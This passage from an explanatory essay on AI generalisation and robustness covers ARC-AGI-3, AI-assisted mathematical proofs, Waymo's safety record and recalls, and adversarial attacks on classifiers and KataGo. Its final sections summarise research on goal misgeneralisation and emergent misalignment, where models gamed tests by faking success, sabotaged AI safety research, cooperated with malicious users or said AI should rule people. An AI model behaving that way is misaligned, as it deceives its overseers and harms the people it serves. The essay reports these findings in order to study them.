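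This is good evidence that a model can learn a new game from its own notes, without keeping its private reasoning. But Frieder chose to have the agents test and record hypotheses, and one selected entry for each version also used weights trained with reinforcement learning. In Chollet's terms, the developer did some of the generalising. Frieder attributes the high scores to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to any single component.

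Alexis Fox and colleagues won the paper prize for another approach to memory. They gave a model a record of everything it had seen and done and let it search that record with code. This avoids both the deletion OpenAI complained about and the hidden summaries its adapter uses.

### What ARC Prize concludes

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched version 3, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. In the games, unlike in ordinary life, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and there is always a definite goal, even if the player has to find it.

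Another reason for caution is that a company could train its model on generated practice games, just as it could on generated practice grids, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has. The model would still have to discover each new game's rules, but it would start with a very good idea of what such rules are like. Experienced video game players have a similar advantage, and ARC Prize didn't select its testers for that experience.

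The result also casts doubt on the foundation's claim in *ARC-AGI-3*, written in April, that current models' reasoning is tied to what they know about a field, while people's isn't. Less than five months later, a model learned games designed to require almost no outside knowledge, and it needed less experience than most people do. Either the claim no longer holds for the best models, or the games have become a field those models know.

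ARC Prize is working on version 4, which it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that version 4 will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as applying known ones. Some tasks in research mathematics already seem to fit that description.

### Proofs that nobody had written

GPT-5.6 Sol's low game scores puzzled OpenAI partly because the model had just solved the *cycle double cover conjecture*, an open problem since the 1970s. The conjecture states that if a network of points joined by lines stays connected when any single line is cut, it has a collection of loops that together cover each line exactly twice.

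The outlines of a cube's six faces cover every edge twice, since each edge borders two faces. The same method works for any network that can be drawn on paper without crossings. Other networks are harder. If each of three houses has a line to each of three wells, some of the nine lines must cross, so there are no faces to use. Three loops that each pass through all six points can still cover every line twice (3 × 6 = 2 × 9). A proof has to show that such a set of loops exists for every network, and there are infinitely many networks.

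The Riemann hypothesis is older and much more famous. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the other points have a real part of exactly ½. If so, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be, and the number of primes below x stays within roughly √x of a standard estimate. Computers had checked trillions of these points without finding an exception, but that left infinitely many unchecked.

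The mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Claude to produce the proof of November 2026. OpenAI produced another much-discussed result that year, a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force. Faisal reports that, in ARC Prize's view, these proofs and success on version 3 rely on the same abilities: finding goals, planning, memory and exploration.

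Planning, memory and exploration are plausible candidates for the shared abilities, because a long proof needs all three. Finding the goal is a less convincing candidate. A player of version 3 has to discover what winning means, whereas the Riemann hypothesis has been stated precisely for more than 150 years. A prover does have to invent intermediate goals, such as a lemma that would make the next step possible. GPT-5.6 Sol's uneven record also suggests that the shared abilities don't fully explain performance, although its harness accounts for part of the unevenness.

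People had stated the problems, judged them worth solving and developed most of the mathematics around them. Alpöge also worked on the Riemann proof itself, and a joint proof can be correct whichever partner had the decisive idea. When a computer checks a proof, people still have to make sure the formal statement means what they intended, because a correct proof of a slightly different statement would also pass.

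### New territory or new combinations?

Memorisation and shortcuts make benchmark results hard to interpret, but neither can explain a proof of an open problem. A model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist, so Chollet's table of stored situations wouldn't help. Shortcuts don't help either, because each step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones, and getting a few cases right by luck doesn't prove a claim about infinitely many.

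A sceptic can reply that the pieces were familiar. Mathematicians have published an enormous number of theorems, techniques and failed attempts, and a model trained on most of them could find a combination that nobody had tried. Many proofs, including many by people, probably arise this way. This is a weak objection to calling them reasoning, because one definition considered at the start counts such recombination as reasoning. The small models trained on letter operations couldn't recombine what they had learned.

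Of the distribution changes described earlier, a proof like this involves a new combination of parts and probably a more complex solution. But the relation between problems and right answers stays fixed, because a valid inference remains valid in a new branch of mathematics. For a spam filter, that relation can change when a new user has different tastes. So mathematics tests generalisation to harder and stranger problems under fixed rules, and a system that excels at this could still cope badly when the rules change.

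Checking matters even more for the "robust" half of Oltramari's definition. With enough attempts, even a model that usually fails may find a correct proof, and a checker discards the rest, whereas a driverless car can't discard its failures. Faisal reports ARC Prize's own summary of the year as being that frontier AI can *exhaustively* work through open problems once someone has formalised them, which describes persistence as much as insight.

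A list of successes also leaves out the problems on which models got nowhere, so it doesn't show how often they succeed. A fixed set of questions avoids this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Someone already knew those answers, so the problems are less novel than the Riemann hypothesis. But 98% is very hard to explain by a few lucky runs, and it suggests that the best models, which are occasionally brilliant at hard mathematics, are now also reliable at it.

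The proofs are therefore strong evidence of generalising from experience, the first half of the definition, because a system that learned from existing mathematics used what it learned to settle questions outside it. Results in mathematics can't establish how far this extends to fields without a checker.

### Physics as it stood in 1911

Mathematicians had worked on all these problems with modern tools, and a model trained on the modern literature may have picked up hints from their work. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has proposed a test that would rule out hints from later work. Developers would train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

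This would give testers control over the training distribution, which they normally have only with small models and artificial tasks. Mercury's orbit also provides a good check on the answer. Astronomers already knew in 1911 that the orbit turns about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory allows, and general relativity predicts that extra amount.

The test would be hard to run cleanly. Old books often survive in later editions with modern introductions, and a single stray paragraph about curved space could reveal the answer. Much less text existed in 1911, so a system trained on it might be weak at everything, and its failure would then be little evidence about its ability to invent. The question could also give away part of the answer, because asking for "a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity" reveals which problem is ready to be solved, much as Gick and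 Holyoak's hint revealed which story to use.

Success wouldn't end the argument about recombination either. By 1911 physicists had special relativity and Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same. Mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces and the algebra for calculating with it. Someone still had to see that these belonged together and then find the right equations. Einstein needed help with the first step, and his friend Marcel Grossmann pointed him to the geometry in 1912. If putting those pieces together counts as invention, then recombination can be a form of invention, and it is more useful to ask how far apart the pieces were and how little help the solver had.

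A single theory is also a very small test. Developers could repeat the exercise with other cut-off dates and discoveries, including presumably easier ones that many people made independently, to get a scale instead of a single pass or fail. Thousands of physicists had access to the same journals as Einstein in 1911 and didn't find general relativity, so a system that also missed it could still be reasoning as well as most of them.

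## Robust behaviour in the open world

Oltramari's definition requires robust behaviour as well as generalisation, and one of his examples is a student driver. Robust behaviour is harder on roads than in games or mathematics because a collision cannot be undone, whereas a player in ARC-AGI-3 can undo a move and a proof checker rejects bad attempts.

### Three meanings of "robust"

*Average performance under change* is how often a system does the right thing across unfamiliar cases, with common cases counting more than rare ones. *Worst-case performance* is how often it does the right thing when an opponent picks the cases. *Safe failure* means avoiding harm when the system doesn't know what to do, for example by stopping or asking a person.

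Overall accuracy, accuracy on the hardest kind of situation and the number of dangerous mistakes can each favour a different system. Suppose three driving systems each face 1,000 unfamiliar scenes, with 100 of each of ten kinds, such as floods and dark traffic lights. System A gets every scene right in nine kinds but only half in the tenth. System B gets 90 right in every kind. System C gets 90 right in five kinds and 70 in the other five. A and B drive on and make a dangerous mistake whenever they get a scene wrong, while C stops safely in 195 of its 200 failures. A is therefore the most accurate overall, at 95%, B has the highest accuracy on its worst kind, at 90%, and C makes the fewest dangerous mistakes, at most five.

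| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| Right in its worst kind of scene | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Dangerous mistakes in 1,000 scenes | 50 | 100 | 5 |

Each system comes first in one row and last in another. A would suit a delivery robot whose mistakes do little harm. B is the best choice if someone is trying to make the system fail, since an opponent who knew A's weakness could exploit it to cut A's success rate from 95% to 50%. C looks best for carrying passengers, as long as stopping is safe.

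That last condition matters a lot. Let p be the chance that driving on causes a crash, and suppose a crash costs L and a stop costs s. Stopping is better when

pL > s

If a crash is 10,000 times as harmful as a stop, the car should stop whenever the probability of crashing if it continues is above 1 in 10,000. But the car has to estimate that probability in the situations where it has the least experience. The harm from stopping also varies, from very little in a parking bay to a great deal on a railway crossing.

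### The safety record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the most informative record. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
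| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The human rate for crashes with any injury is corrected upward because police never hear about roughly 32% of them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, which is still large. The human rate for serious injuries is not corrected.

This is strong evidence of good average performance. Small novelties come up often on city streets, such as a sofa in the road or a cyclist on the wrong side, and a system that could handle only what it had seen before could hardly have done this well. Oltramari's 2023 complaint about self-driving cars no longer applies to the best system when it drives on ordinary streets.

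An average can hide a rare weakness, though. The figures imply that the cars had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Suppose the cars always mishandle some strange situation that comes up once every ten million miles, which would mean 27 failures in the whole record. If one in nine of those failures seriously hurt someone, they would account for all three serious crashes, and the overall reduction would still be 95%.

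Waymo also chooses where and when its cars drive. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on roads the company has already mapped. The human benchmark leaves out freeways. The record therefore covers only the conditions Waymo has accepted, and it can't show how the cars would do in the ones it avoids.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city. According to Fortune (2025), some Waymo cars stopped at the lights and failed to cross, and others stopped in the middle of the intersection, so drivers had to swerve around them.

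Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars already treated a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of a large power cut. The cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, which had worked in smaller power cuts. With so many lights out at once, however, requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

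A backlog can build quickly. In a hypothetical case where staff can answer 200 requests an hour, nobody waits long if 150 arrive. If 1,000 arrive, 800 are still unanswered after an hour, and a car joining the queue at that point waits four hours.

Asking for help is a sensible fallback for a single car, but here hundreds of cars faced the same problem at once, and each one that stopped made stopping more disruptive for the rest. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats every car as independent. The fallback also relied on mobile phone networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked those out too.

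Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over. It then updated the whole fleet so that cars receive information about regional power cuts and can cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its confirmation rules and emergency procedures.

A person who has driven past five dark traffic lights works out that the power is off and expects the sixth to be dark. Waymo's engineers, not its cars, drew that conclusion after the event and arranged for the cars to get information about power cuts, so in Chollet's terms the developers did the generalising. Waymo doesn't describe the change as extra training.

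### Fixes that didn't settle the matter

Several of Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 show the same division of labour working less well. Waymo's reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, are unusually specific about what went wrong.

American drivers have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo self-driving cars that stopped correctly and then drove on too early. Waymo had designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. In August 2025 a software release changed how they predict what other road users will do. After that, a waiting car sometimes concluded that it was in the bus's way and "reasoned that it should proceed". Both aims were reasonable, but the car wrongly put keeping out of the bus's way ahead of staying stopped.

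In November 2025 Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a year later NHTSA began to review whether the fix was adequate, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. The incidents show that the cars can mishandle a situation that is in every driving manual, so not every failure on the road is caused by novelty. They don't show that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers at this, because people pass stopped school buses too.

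In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Detecting the danger is often the hard part, but the system did that and still didn't fail safely. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

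Freeway construction zones have been the most persistent problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to the report, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In June Waymo released software that recognised these zones better, gave them more weight and slowed the car near them. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

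The problem returned in the autumn. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. One car also tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November and that the company then paused freeway trips everywhere. Waymo's remedy for now is to stay off freeways. A second recall covered cars that didn't stay stopped when police gave them hand signals.

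Incursions continued after the fix, but we can't tell from these counts whether they became rarer without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after June. Each construction zone has its own arrangement of cones, signs and vehicles, and the most likely explanation for the continued incursions is that the update handled layouts like the earlier ones better than it handled later ones. The recall reports call the remedies software updates, which could mean retraining a network or rewriting a rule. Either way, engineers decided what the cars should learn from each incident.

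If the system includes the company, which is a fair way to describe the service, then restricting the cars is a form of safe failure, and one update can correct thousands of cars at once, which no driving school can do for its students. But the fleet often has to wait for the next release to adapt to an unfamiliar situation, whereas Oltramari's student adapts while still in it.

### When someone wants the system to fail

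People sometimes deliberately try to defeat driving systems. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign. An image classifier then mistook it for a different sign in 84.8% of frames in video from a moving car. The classifier was a small research model, not part of a commercial car. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet, relying on the cars to fail safely.

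The best-studied example of worst-case failure comes from the board game Go. The program KataGo plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The second program could consult a copy of KataGo to predict its replies, and won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

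In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it so that no empty point touches it. The Go program KataGo faced an opponent that wasn't good at the game. The opponent built a small group, let KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, whereas a competent amateur would normally notice the danger in time.

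KataGo normally beats every human, amateurs beat the adversarial programs, and those programs beat KataGo. People could also learn the programs' strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games without help from a computer. Letting KataGo examine many more positions before each move made the attack less effective but didn't fully make up for its wrong judgement about which groups were safe.

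KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* Each defence gave some protection against known attacks. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-picked positions from the attack | 91% |
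| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A new program with a different type of network | 78% |

Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. A person who understood why the first ring was in danger would recognise the others, but the retrained programs had apparently learned to handle particular versions of the trick without learning the general idea.

These results date from 2022 to 2024 and concern programs built for a single game, but they refute the idea that superhuman average performance ensures worst-case robustness. Go was a favourable place to look for robustness because its rules are fixed and its programs train by playing against themselves. How much this matters depends on who will use the system. A Go student who wants a sparring partner can ignore the ring attack, but a bank that uses AI to detect fraud should expect criminals to look for a similar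 weakness in its system.

### Skilful, but with the wrong aim

In all these cases, it is at least clear what the system should have done. Goal misgeneralisation is a stranger failure, because the system stays competent but pursues the wrong goal.

The standard example is a video game called CoinRun. The player runs and jumps through a randomly generated level, avoiding monsters and pits, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles in levels it had never seen, but it usually ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

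Going to the far right had earned the same reward as getting the coin on every training level, so nothing in the agent's experience favoured getting the coin. Putting the coin somewhere else in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer, just as adding a few photographs of cows on beaches can stop a classifier from learning that green means cow. A shortcut like this makes a classifier give a wrong label, but it can make an agent carry out a long series of actions competently in pursuit of the wrong goal.

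In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening them. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so picking up every key was a good idea. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

Further training can change a language model's aims in a less predictable way. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics, but afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators, gave dangerous advice or declared that AI should rule over people. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions, and the original model never did. The questions were chosen to bring out the effect, so 20% isn't a typical rate.

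The broad change did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the assistant's code was the same. So the bad code alone wasn't the cause. The model seems to have generalised from what the examples implied about the assistant, something like "this assistant harms the people it works for".

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models with only half a billion weights. It can be easy to reverse, and in 2025 researchers at OpenAI restored normal behaviour in a model they had misaligned this way by training it on a few hundred good examples.

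In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a setup closer to how products are trained than training on deliberately harmful advice. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test report success without solving the problem, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and sometimes tried to sabotage research on AI safety. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-like conversations, but the bad behaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

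Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the wider effect, even though the model still cheated. As in the security class result, training on the same actions generalised differently once the context made them legitimate.

Emergent misalignment is better described as generalising too far, and in an unwanted direction, than as failing to generalise. The models learned a broad pattern of behaviour from narrow training and applied it to questions quite unlike the training examples, which is close to what the first half of Oltramari's definition requires.

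### Should the definition mention the goal?

Behaviour can only be robust relative to some goal. The CoinRun agent was very robust at reaching the right-hand end of a level but very bad at collecting coins, so whether it counts as robust depends on which goal the definition specifies. The obvious fix is to require that behaviour in novel situations still serve the *intended* goal, as safe driving does in Oltramari's example.

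This repair confuses ability with obedience. A burglar who gets into an unfamiliar house by adapting what he learned from other houses is reasoning well, whatever the owner intended. Under the amended definition, a highly capable system with a bad aim would have no high-level reasoning, and people might take that as a sign that it was harmless. A system that refused a harmful instruction from its owner could also fail the definition, unless someone first decided whose intentions count.

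It seems better to leave the definition neutral and have testers state a goal, then report both whether the system can achieve it in new situations and whether it does so when left to itself. Anyone deciding whether to use a system needs both results, because they can differ. In CoinRun, the agent could clearly get past the obstacles to reach a coin, but usually didn't go for it.

Distinguishing a lack of ability from wrong priorities is harder outside a game. The cars that drove on past school buses had already stopped, so they had the ability but the wrong priorities. Waymo attributed its cars' behaviour in construction zones to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone, which leaves both possibilities open. Testers can sometimes identify the cause by changing the instructions or the reward. If the system then succeeds in the same situation, it already had the ability.

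The difference also determines the remedy. More practice helps a system that lacks the ability, but more practice on the same levels would only have made the CoinRun agent better at running past the coin.
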